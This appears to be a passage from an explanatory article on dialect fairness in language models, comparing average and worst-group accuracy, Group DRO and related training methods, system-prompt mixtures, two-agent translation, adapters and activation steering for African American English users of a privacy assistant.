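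Here w is the group's measured error rate, u is the error rate for everyone, and s is the group's true share of the questions. For each question, the labelling error is the estimated probability that the user belongs to the group, minus 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. The average labelling error is ε among the questions the system got wrong and ε′ among those it got right. In the example above, ε is −0.32 and ε′ is −0.36, and the formula gives a bias of about 0.126, the difference between the measured error rate of 40% and the true rate of 27.4%.

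Calculating ε and ε′ requires the true labels, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results. A company could narrow the plausible values by asking a sample of its users which variety they speak and comparing their answers with the detector's predictions.

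## Average accuracy against worst-group accuracy

Suppose that 90% of the people who use a privacy assistant write in SAE and the other 10% write in AAE. The designers must choose between two versions of the assistant, which answer these shares of questions correctly:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| AAE | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mean weighted by users | 0.608 | 0.598 |
| Unweighted mean of the two groups | 0.56 | 0.59 |
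| Worst-group score | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Over 10,000 questions, System A gives SAE users 180 more correct answers than System B and AAE users 80 fewer. A therefore has the higher mean when every user counts equally, but B has the higher mean when each variety counts equally, as well as the higher worst-group score. Choosing B isn't levelling down, because AAE users gain accuracy when SAE users lose it. If SAE users made up less than 80% of all users, B would score higher on all three measures.

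Papers on dialect usually report the unweighted mean. In Klisura and colleagues' main results, for example, SAE and Aboriginal English each count for a sixth of the average. The unweighted mean also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. If the 10% were counted as five varieties instead of one, each with the same score, A's unweighted mean would drop from 0.56 to 0.52 even though its answers hadn't changed.

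### Training for the average and for the worst group

Developers face the same choice when they train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples:

minimise Σ p_g L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss for group g, and p_g is that group's share of the training data. A group that supplies 10% of the examples has 10% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead minimises the largest group loss:

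minimise max L_g(θ)

If the loss is the share of wrong answers, System A has a lower average loss than System B (0.392 against 0.402) but a higher worst-group loss (0.50 against 0.42).

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe a practical way to apply Group DRO to neural networks. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training repeats these steps:

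1. Take an example from one group and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose SAE and AAE start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.4 and 0.8, and η is 0.5, which is far larger than usual. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses never changed, the weight for AAE would reach 0.88 after ten updates for each group. Normally the extra weight lowers the AAE loss, so the weights shift more slowly as the two losses converge. The reweighting adds less than 5% to the training time.

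Sagawa and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showing a waterbird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The third was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Contradictions often contained words like "never", so a model could learn to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction and fail when a sentence containing it followed from the other.

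The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples. "Equal sampling" is a simpler remedy, in which training uses examples from every group equally often.

| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Equal sampling: average | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
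| Sentence pairs | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Sampling all groups equally failed on the sentence pairs, where some groups are harder to learn and need more than equal weight in training.

In tests on classifying hair colour and sentence pairs, Group DRO made almost no difference until the researchers stopped the model from memorising its training data. A model that gets every training example right has almost no loss in any group, so its average loss and worst-group loss are both already close to the best possible. The two objectives conflict again on new examples. One hair-colour model got at least 99.9% of the training pictures right in every group, but only 41.1% of new pictures in its worst group. To prevent memorisation, the researchers stopped training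 early or penalised large parameters.

They also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. This gives small groups extra weight, because models tend to do worse on new examples from groups they have seen little of. On the bird pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

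Researchers still use Group DRO, though not always to protect groups of people. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how often a language model currently solved them and gave more weight to the hard ones. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of maths problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 9% to 13%, relative to standard training. A privacy assistant trained this way might still answer AAE questions poorly, since hard questions in SAE could far outnumber those in AAE.

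### Training without group labels

Most companies don't know which variety each user speaks. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed a method for this case. The developer decides only how small a group to protect, such as 10% of users. Training then minimises the average of this quantity over all examples, where c is a cut-off:

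[max(0, loss − c)]²

Examples with a loss below the cut-off c have no influence on training, and those furthest above it have the most. If the model performs badly on a group, many of that group's examples will be above the cut-off, so training will concentrate on them even if no one has identified the group. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a measure based on this average is never lower than the loss of any group of at least the chosen size.

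They also wanted to prevent a problem that grows over time. People who get poor results stop using a system, which leaves less data about their group, and the next version may serve them even worse. Their model of this process is:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users

Suppose each round lasts a month, and System A keeps 62% of its SAE users and 50% of its AAE users, the same as its scores for the two groups. If 900 SAE users and 100 AAE users join every month, the totals settle at about 2,368 and 200, so AAE speakers fall from 10% of users to 7.8%. With System B, their share settles at 9.6%. System A's user-weighted mean would rise from 0.608 to 0.611 because AAE speakers, whom it serves less well, would make up a smaller share of its users, and a company that tracked only this mean would think the system was improving.

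In a simulation with two groups of equal starting size, ordinary training left almost nobody in one group after 500 rounds. The new method stayed stable, with an accuracy of about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues then tested a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained ten versions on 366,361 tweets, varying the training method and the share of tweets in AAE. A thousand online workers each used one version to copy out ten tweets, either all in AAE or all in SAE. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the program. The researchers used these answers to estimate how the user base would change over time. For AAE, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for SAE.

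The program was simple, since it predicted each word only from the one before. The researchers assigned tweets to workers regardless of which variety of English the workers spoke, so the test measured how well the program handled African American English (AAE) text but not how AAE speakers would feel about using it.

Without group labels, the method can't distinguish a poorly served group from bad data. Spam and wrong reference answers also produce high losses, so they get extra weight too. On PrivacyQA, some of that weight would go to questions whose answers the experts disputed.

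### When the conflict is real

A model that is too simple for its task can't serve everyone well. In an example adapted from Hashimoto and colleagues, a program must output one number for everybody, but the right number is −1 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest. The loss is the distance from the right number. If the program outputs −1, the majority has no loss and the minority has a loss of 2, for an average of 0.2. If it outputs 0, everyone has a loss of 1, which halves the worst-group loss but makes the average five times as high. A program that could output a separate number for each group would have no loss.

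Limited data can also cause a conflict. Developers sometimes save money by training on a small part of a dataset, chosen to resemble the whole as closely as possible. In *FairCore*, Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues prove that each group's extra error then has a minimum proportional to n/n_g, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group. This ratio is 10 for a group with 10% of the data and 1.1 for a group with 90%. If the two groups' examples are equally varied, the minimum is nine times as high for the smaller group.

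In other cases the conflict comes from a misleading measure of which group is worst off. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognition models on sets of six languages. The models' training loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, even when the transcripts contain few errors. Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight, although the models already recognised it well. Compared with ordinary training, Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 tests and the error rate of the worst language in seven.

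Bartelds and colleagues corrected this by comparing batches of equal duration and by slowing the growth of weights that were already large. The corrected method lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 tests and had the lowest average error rate in 13. In one test, the error rate for Japanese was 90.0% with ordinary training, 62.2% with Group DRO and 57.5% with the corrected method. The averages across the six languages were 26.0%, 29.2% and 24.3%. The corrected method improved on ordinary training in both measures, so the higher average under Group DRO was not a necessary result of helping Japanese speakers.

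Wrong group labels can also distort training. If a detector recognises only the questions with the most AAE features, Group DRO will protect those questions and treat the other AAE questions as SAE.

Another weakness of Group DRO is that it ignores every group except the worst. Zhou, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Multilingual Machine Translation*, compare two hypothetical translation models for three languages. One has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, and the other has a loss of 1.0 for every language. Group DRO selects the second model because its highest loss is slightly lower, even though it is much worse on two of the three languages.

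They propose a softer rule that limits how far the weights can move from each language's share of the data. If the three languages have equal shares, the limit in their example lets the worst language's weight rise from a third to about 0.54. The weighted loss is then 0.64 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the rule prefers the first. They tested it on translation into English from four languages, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations:

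| Training method | German | French | Tamil | Turkish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages sampled by amount of data | 29.98 | 30.32 | 15.81 | 19.85 | 23.99 |
| Languages sampled almost equally | 28.75 | 30.71 | 15.80 | 22.44 | 24.43 |
| Group DRO | 26.72 | 29.13 | 15.78 | 21.89 | 23.38 |
| Softer rule | 29.67 | 31.75 | 16.48 | 22.33 | 25.06 |

German supplied half of the training data and Turkish 4%. Compared with sampling by amount of data, the softer sampling rule raised the scores for French, Tamil and Turkish and lowered the score for German by 0.31. Its average was higher even when languages were weighted by their amount of data (28.8 against 28.3). Plain Group DRO did not help even Tamil, the lowest-scoring language.

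Choosing between Systems A and B is necessary only if everyone must use the same system. An assistant could instead use A for questions in SAE, scoring 0.62, and B for questions in AAE, scoring 0.58. Its user-weighted mean would be 0.616, higher than that of either system alone. The assistant would have to identify the variety of each question. So would a model with dialect adapters, which are small added modules that each adjust the model for one variety.

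### Choosing system prompts

A company that rents another firm's model may be unable to retrain it, but it can usually change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's question. Xu, Yang and colleagues apply the idea behind Group DRO to choosing system prompts in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (August 2026).

The study used 60 new questions about consumer finance and 60 medical questions from a test set that *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each question had 24 phrasings. The finance phrasings combined two languages (English and Chinese), high or low financial literacy, high or low assets, and three ways of asking (directly, in confusion or from a misconception). The medical phrasings combined the same two languages, high or low health literacy, formal or colloquial wording, and three ways of opening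 the question. Neither set included groups defined by dialect.

GPT-5.4 drafted 55 system prompts for each subject, with aims such as completeness or practical detail, and the researchers reviewed them. Five models (Qwen 3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout) answered every phrasing under every prompt. GPT-5.4-mini then marked each answer from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures: how much information it left out or weakened, how complete it was, and how easy it was to act on. On 250 finance answers, its marks matched those of a trained human annotator 80% to 92% of the time across the three measures. Each prompt had 72 average scores, one for each combination of the 24 phrasings and three measures.

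Choosing at random between prompts can give the worst-scoring group a better average score than any single prompt does. Suppose lower scores are better, and one prompt scores 1.2 on formal questions and 2.0 on colloquial ones, while another scores 2.0 and 1.2. Either prompt alone has a worst score of 2.0. If an assistant picks between them with equal probability for each question, it averages 1.6 on both kinds.

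Xu and colleagues look for the mixture with the lowest worst score, t. If wᵢ is the weight of prompt i and Lᵢₛ is its result on score s, the problem is to minimise t under these conditions:

- Σ wᵢLᵢₛ ≤ t for each of the 72 scores;
- the mean of the 72 scores is at most 1.005 times the mean for the prompt with the best average;
- no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

The limit of 1.005 lets the mean loss rise by at most 0.5%. Every condition is linear in the weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The researchers used 20 of the 60 questions in each subject to find the weights and the other 40 to test them. The resulting mixtures contained two to six prompts.

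The mixtures reduced the loss by about 13% compared with no added prompt, but choosing the one prompt with the best average score achieved most of that reduction. The table shows the reduction in loss on the test questions, averaged over the five models and two subjects. The column for the best average prompt comes from Xu and colleagues' published scores.

| Measure | Best average prompt | Mixture |
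|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 72 scores | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Mean of the worst 18 scores | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Single worst score | 12.2% | 13.7% |

Compared with the prompt that had the best average score, the mixture raised the worst quarter of scores by 0.029 points on the five-point scale. This gain was small but appeared in all ten combinations of model and subject (p = 0.002). The single worst score rose by 0.036 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.114), and the overall mean rose by only 0.002.

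Even the gain in the worst quarter may be partly an artefact of averaging. A mixture's score is a weighted average over several prompts, so it varies less by chance, and the worst (highest) of 72 scores tends to be lower when there is less chance variation. Choosing a single prompt by its worst score brought almost no benefit on new questions, where the worst score averaged 2.201, compared with 2.204 for the prompt with the best average score.

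Compared with the best average prompt, the mixture improved 19.7% of the finance scores and 27.1% of the medical scores, but slightly more got worse. The rest stayed the same. The mean hardly changed because the improvements were larger than the losses.

### Questions that suggest low literacy

Literacy had the most consistent effect of any difference in phrasing. The low-literacy versions asked for the same information in less technical and structured language. The models' answers to them scored 0.118 points worse for missing or weakened information in medicine and 0.094 points worse in finance. Completeness fell by almost the same amounts. Answers to low-literacy finance questions were also harder to act on, by 0.060 points, but in medicine this difference wasn't significant. When the researchers swapped the literacy labels at random 1,000 times, the differences were never as large as the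 real ones.

*MIRA*, which appeared in May 2026, reports the same pattern in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered all the medical questions, but their answers to low-literacy phrasings left out more information. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors, so a test of accuracy alone would not have detected the omissions.

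One test question, written in low-literacy wording, was about how people with type 2 diabetes should choose foods that raise blood sugar slowly. Under the best average prompt, the answer explained the glycaemic index but left out the cut-off for a low value. Under the main prompt in the mixture, the answer included the cut-off of 55. Readers who know the subject could supply that number themselves, but others may not realise it is missing.

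For this reason, Xu and colleagues apply the term "fairness" only to literacy, and treat language, wording and the other differences as tests of robustness. Their results combine the worst scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement was on low-literacy questions. The literacy results also can't replace a test of AAE, because its speakers may be highly literate and know the technical terms. In the medical questions, colloquial wording had no significant effect on its own.

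### Counting users or protecting the minimum

The argument for weighting by users is that every person's answer matters equally. System A gives 100 more correct answers per 10,000 questions than System B, and a company that chooses B has to explain to the users it serves worse, who are the majority, why their answers counted for less. System B is the better choice only if a correct answer for an AAE user counts more than 2.25 times as much as one for an SAE user.

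One reason to give worst-group accuracy more weight is that improvements may matter less as accuracy rises. A person who can usually rely on an assistant probably loses little if it becomes slightly less reliable, while a person who gets a wrong answer half the time may be unable to use it at all. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Hashimoto and colleagues cite as a critic of Rawls, offered diminishing returns as an alternative to always favouring the worst-off. On his view, AAE users could receive extra but limited weight.

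A defender of user weighting can reply that a correct answer benefits the person who asked, not a group. An SAE speaker who is wrongly told that an app keeps her location private is in as much danger as an AAE speaker told the same thing. This is true of any single question, but the same people ask many questions, so a difference in error rates adds up. Over 100 questions, System A gives an AAE user 50 wrong answers and an SAE user 38, while System B gives them 42 and 40.

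Each group's share of current users is also a poor guide to whom a system should serve, because it depends on how well the system has served that group in the past. If speakers of African American English stop using an assistant that serves them badly, weighting by current users makes their problems count for less as they leave. A company could instead weight by each group's share of everyone who might need the assistant, though it would have to estimate those shares from surveys.

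Hashimoto and colleagues defend worst-group accuracy by appealing to Rawls, who held that an arrangement that does the most for the worst-off is fair and stable, since minorities have reason to accept it. Critics object that this rule is extremely risk-averse. Taken literally, it would justify lowering accuracy by five percentage points for nearly everyone to raise it by one point for a group with 0.1% of the users. With a group that small, the gain might also be due to chance.

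It may also be impossible to raise the worst group's score much by changing the system. If a program has rewritten questions into a dialect so badly that even its speakers can't understand them, training for the worst group will focus on those questions to the detriment of other groups. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem in translation by subtracting from each language's loss the loss that ordinary training achieves for it. Each language's weight in training then depends on how much worse the model does than it could. For dialect, a comparable baseline might be how well speakers answer the same questions.

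A limit on the average loss, like the one Xu and colleagues use, is a reasonable compromise because it rules out the extreme cases. But its effect depends on how the average is weighted. Xu and colleagues count all 24 phrasings equally, however many people use each one. By that method, System B has a lower mean loss than System A (0.41 against 0.44), so it passes any limit. If each phrasing is weighted by its number of users, B's mean loss is 2.6% higher than A's, and a limit of 0.5% would exclude it. Designers who think eight more correct answers in a hundred for AAE users justify two fewer for SAE users would have to allow an increase of about 3%.

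## Ways to narrow the gap

Klisura and colleagues wrote prompts that give one language model two roles, without retraining any model. The Dialect Agent translates each question into Standard American English, the Privacy Agent reads the policy and answers the question, and the Dialect Agent then checks the answer.

### How the two-agent system handles a question

One of their AAE questions is "which information, if any, do that app sell to other people?" Suppose the policy contains the sentence "We provide email addresses to advertising partners for a fee." On the PrivacyQA task, the system might work like this:

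1. The Dialect Agent receives the question and a short description of AAE. It returns "What information, if any, does that app sell to others?"
2. The Privacy Agent receives the translation and the policy sentence. It explains whether the sentence directly addresses the question, then labels it. Here it chooses "Irrelevant", because the sentence doesn't contain the word "sell".
3. The Dialect Agent compares the label and explanation with the original question. It answers "Disagree", because handing over addresses for a fee is a sale.
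4. The Privacy Agent reads the objection and changes the label to "Relevant".
5. The Dialect Agent agrees, and the system returns the label.

The Privacy Agent revises at most twice. On PolicyQA it writes a short answer instead of a label.

Because the objection in this invented case doesn't concern dialect, the same check would have corrected the same mistake for a user who wrote in SAE. A higher score for AAE therefore doesn't by itself show that translation helped.

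### Results on both datasets

The table gives the average F1 across six varieties, followed by the gap between the highest and lowest.

| Model and dataset | One prompt | One prompt with examples | Two agents | Two agents with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, PrivacyQA | 0.335 / 0.093 | 0.565 / 0.058 | 0.587 / 0.025 | 0.598 / 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrivacyQA | 0.368 / 0.144 | 0.476 / 0.100 | 0.528 / 0.029 | 0.530 / 0.033 |
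| DeepSeek-R1 14B, PrivacyQA | 0.527 / 0.037 | 0.549 / 0.064 | 0.577 / 0.017 | 0.572 / 0.073 |
| GPT-4o-mini, PolicyQA | 0.337 / 0.029 | 0.449 / 0.055 | 0.452 / 0.020 | 0.471 / 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PolicyQA | 0.266 / 0.079 | 0.371 / 0.080 | 0.370 / 0.023 | 0.387 / 0.028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, PolicyQA | 0.434 / 0.033 | 0.473 / 0.046 | 0.472 / 0.032 | 0.482 / 0.020 |

With or without worked examples, the second agent raised the average for every model on both datasets. It also narrowed the gap in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on PrivacyQA with examples, where SAE fell from first place to last. Without examples, the two-agent system roughly matched or beat a single prompt with examples.

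The abstract highlights two results for GPT-4o-mini without examples, both for Standard American English (SAE), the variety that needed the least improvement. The model's score rose by 0.207 to 0.601 on PrivacyQA and by 0.112 to 0.464 on PolicyQA.

Klisura and colleagues also write that the system reduced disparities by up to 82%, measured by the largest difference between varieties. No single model in the table shows an 82% reduction. Llama 3.1 comes closest on PrivacyQA, where its gap fell by 80%, from 0.144 to 0.029. The PrivacyQA figures give 82% only if GPT-4o-mini's gap with one prompt (0.093) is compared to DeepSeek-R1's gap with two agents (0.017), which wouldn't show how the system affected either model.

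Some of the two-agent scores also differ between the main results and the appendix. GPT-4o-mini's SAE score with two agents and no examples is 0.601 in one and 0.610 in the other. With the higher score, its gap is 0.034 instead of 0.025, a reduction of 63% rather than 73%. DeepSeek-R1's SAE score in the same setting is either 0.582 or 0.562, so its smallest gap is 0.017 or 0.021. The same two-agent scores for Llama 3.1 on PrivacyQA appear under rural AAE in the main results but under AAE in the appendix.

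The appendix also covers many more varieties. The next table compares the PrivacyQA gap before and after the second agent, without examples. For each model, the last column uses every variety with a published score in both conditions.

| Model | Gap across six varieties | Gap across all varieties listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.093 to 0.025 | 0.093 to 0.040 (47 varieties) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.144 to 0.029 | 0.125 to 0.062 (48 varieties) |
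| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.037 to 0.017 | 0.056 to 0.051 (43 varieties) |

The improvement is smaller on the longer lists, and for DeepSeek-R1 it nearly disappears. Even if the system served all the varieties equally well, chance would produce a gap of about 0.02 among that many, so some of the remaining gap is due to chance. Still, AAE has the lowest score on the longer lists for both GPT-4o-mini (0.570) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.551). The main results don't show this because their six varieties include rural AAE but not AAE.

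### What caused the gain

Questions in SAE need no translation, so SAE scores show how much the rest of the system contributed. The appendix gives them at each stage on PrivacyQA, without examples:

| Model | One prompt | Two agents, first answer | Two agents, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.394 | 0.532 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.469 | 0.514 | 0.549 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.562 |

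GPT-4o-mini gained 0.138 before the Dialect Agent checked its answers. The most likely cause is the Privacy Agent's prompt, which defines "relevant" and requires an explanation before the label. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, which may be why its first answers didn't improve.

In the main results, GPT-4o-mini's score rose by 0.207 for SAE and by an average of 0.261 for the other five varieties. The SAE gain was about four fifths as large as the average gain for the other five. Better prompting could explain this shared part of the improvement, and translation may explain much of the rest.

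Other evidence also indicates that translation worked. Klisura and colleagues compared the translations with the original SAE questions and got a ROUGE-L score of 80.5 out of 100, which means that the two shared most of their words in the same order. GPT-4o-mini's first answers, without examples, scored between 0.525 and 0.533 in every variety with a published figure. The gap was only 0.008, presumably because the Privacy Agent was reading nearly the same question each time. The check then raised all the scores, and did more for the average than translation did, but it widened the gap to 0.040. For this model, translation therefore did most to equalise the varieties.

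Without examples, the Dialect Agent overrode 23.0% of the first labels on PrivacyQA. Of these overrides, 63.4% corrected an error and 24.1% introduced one, or about 15 corrections and six new errors per 100 labels. With examples, it overrode 31.8% of the labels. Of these overrides, 72.1% corrected an error and 18.7% introduced one, or about 23 corrections and six new errors per 100 labels. Yet the average F1 rose by about 0.06 without examples and only 0.02 to 0.03 with them. The smaller gain is odd given the larger number of net corrections, although F1 doesn't have to follow the share of correct labels.

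Klisura and colleagues also removed the dialect descriptions, telling the Dialect Agent only that it was an expert in English dialects. Removing them barely changed GPT-4o-mini's final average with examples (from 0.597 to 0.589), but it widened the gap. Scores ranged from 0.553 to 0.622 without the descriptions and from 0.585 to 0.611 with them.

The descriptions may improve fairness less than the scores suggest, because the scores without descriptions are in a strange order. The basilect of Fiji, which is far from standard English, scored 0.619, slightly above SAE, while White South African English, which is much closer to SAE, scored 0.567. Some of the wider spread without descriptions may be noise, and a second run would help to show how much.

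To separate the causes, researchers could also test the Privacy Agent's prompt on the untranslated questions and have the model check its own answers with no mention of dialect.

A small experiment on stereotypes also suggests that a checking step is useful. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 sentences in SAE and AAE and asked what the writer was like. Another model rated the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for AAE than for SAE.

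| Model | Plain prompt | Told to ignore dialect | Told to reason in steps | Answer, critique, revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Adding a critic helped all three models, but telling Llama 3.2 to ignore dialect made it worse. The experiment didn't measure whether answers were correct, and 15 sentences are too few for precise comparisons.

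### Training on dialect text and adapters

Developers can also train a model to handle dialect directly, without translation. Mizumoto and colleagues found that training on Japanese dialect data made speech models more robust. Text that pairs an English dialect with standard English is usually scarce, so researchers often generate it with Multi-VALUE.

Full training changes every number in a model. An adapter is a small module that developers insert between the model's layers and train while the rest stays fixed. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, built one adapter per dialect from 1,000 SAE sentences and their Multi-VALUE versions. Training adjusts the adapter to make this distance small:

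loss = ‖representation of the SAE sentence − representation of the dialect sentence‖

A second part of the loss rewards the adapter when another network can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence. If the representations match, later layers trained only on SAE should process both sentences the same way. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

The TADA adapter was tested with RoBERTa on seven language tasks from GLUE. Without it, RoBERTa averaged 83.5 out of 100 in Standard American English and 74.7 in African American English. TADA raised the African American English average to 77.5. Training a separate adapter on dialect text for each task raised it to 80.8, but a developer would have to repeat that work for every new task. TADA also raised scores by 3.9 points in Singaporean English, 0.4 in Nigerian English and 0.3 in Indian English.

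Most of the AAE gain came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On the task closest to PrivacyQA, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the AAE score rose from 90.3 to 91.7. The SAE score was 93.2, so the adapter closed about half of a small gap.

An adapter for each dialect works only if the system knows which one to use. In *DADA*, Liu, Held and Yang (2023) avoided the need to identify the dialect by training nearly 200 adapters, one for each grammatical rule, such as negative concord or missing auxiliary verbs. An extra layer weights each adapter's output based on the text, so a sentence that mixes features from two dialects can draw on adapters for both.

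On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, DADA raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.0 points in five English dialects and by 0.6 points in Standard American English. It did about as well as using a separate adapter for each dialect, and it didn't require identifying the dialect first. But the adapters and the extra layer increased the model from 125 million parameters to 316 million, and ordinary training on a mixture of dialects came within about 0.3 points of DADA's accuracy.

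In both studies, Multi-VALUE produced the dialect text for training and testing. A model could learn the patterns in the program's output and score well without handling real speakers' dialect any better. Held and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how TADA would perform when topic and register change, as they do in natural dialect.

Larger models often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large table of numbers W, training learns two narrow tables, B and A, and adds their product:

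new W = W + BA

LoRA trains two small matrices, B and A, instead of a model's full weight matrix, W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. In *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, Alali and Issam (2026) used LoRA to help a model write and translate Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic. They also merged adapters and had the model choose among several candidate outputs. The combination made the text more faithful to the dialect while preserving its meaning.

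### Understanding dialect and writing it

For *DiaLLM* (July 2026), Painter and colleagues further trained three models on 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and regions, then trained them to follow instructions. The table shows scores on GLUE and on its AAE version before this training and after both stages.

| Model | SAE before | SAE after | AAE before | AAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
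| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its SAE score fell. Gemma's scores fell by at least nine points in both varieties, a case of levelling down. Extra training can damage skills a model already had, so developers need to check the scores as well as the gap.

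Painter and colleagues also trained versions to write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Two speakers of each variety compared replies from Llama without knowing which version wrote each one. Excluding ties, they judged the version trained on dialect replies more dialectal than the standard one in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, no better than chance.

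The researchers then tried to strengthen the dialect with a reward weighted 80% toward dialect features and 20% toward preserving meaning. The training method GRPO produced the most dialect features by this count, but speakers did not find its replies the most dialectal. For Indian and Northern British English, they preferred DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. One of GRPO's replies gave advice that would "align with me core values", which combines the Northern use of "me" for "my" with formal business language.

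This reward would be dangerous for a privacy assistant because a small change in meaning can reverse an answer about data sharing. Training a system to understand a dialect is also more urgent than training it to reply in one, since many speakers want their dialect to be understood but fewer want replies in it. Painter and colleagues accept that not everyone needs replies in dialect, but argue that people should have the option.

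### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without training. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers find a direction in these numbers that separates two kinds of text, then shift the hidden state along it. In July 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* applied the method to six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

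To collect real AAE, the researchers first took 17,495 tweets of at least ten words from a corpus that identifies likely AAE by users' location and demographics. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE, then translated the SAE back into AAE. Translation failed for 16 tweets, ten of them because of a safety filter, leaving 17,479 sets of three texts.

Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the sets. The "91.3% semantic agreement" in the abstract is how often all three gave the same verdict on a translation, not the share of translations that kept their meaning.

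The back-translations serve to test consistency. If a model labels an AAE tweet as negative and its SAE version as neutral, the cause could be dialect or a poor translation. The researchers therefore kept only tweets whose label survived the round trip, and whose back-translation the speakers had judged natural. Their measure is the share of these with the same label in SAE:

cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translation label)

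It ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so between 13% and 48% of the tweets got a different label when the dialect changed.

A low score doesn't always indicate dialect bias, though. A model that picked among the three labels at random would score about 0.33 while treating both dialects alike. The published figures also imply how often each model gave the same label to the two AAE versions of a tweet, shown in the last column here:

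| Model | cDGI | AAE and SAE agree | Two AAE versions agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first four models agreed clearly less often across dialects than within AAE, which is consistent with dialect bias. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama changed their labels about as often between two AAE versions as across dialects, so their low scores mostly reflect unstable labelling.

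The researchers also split each tweet and asked the models to choose between an AAE and an SAE ending. Negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for SAE in every model.

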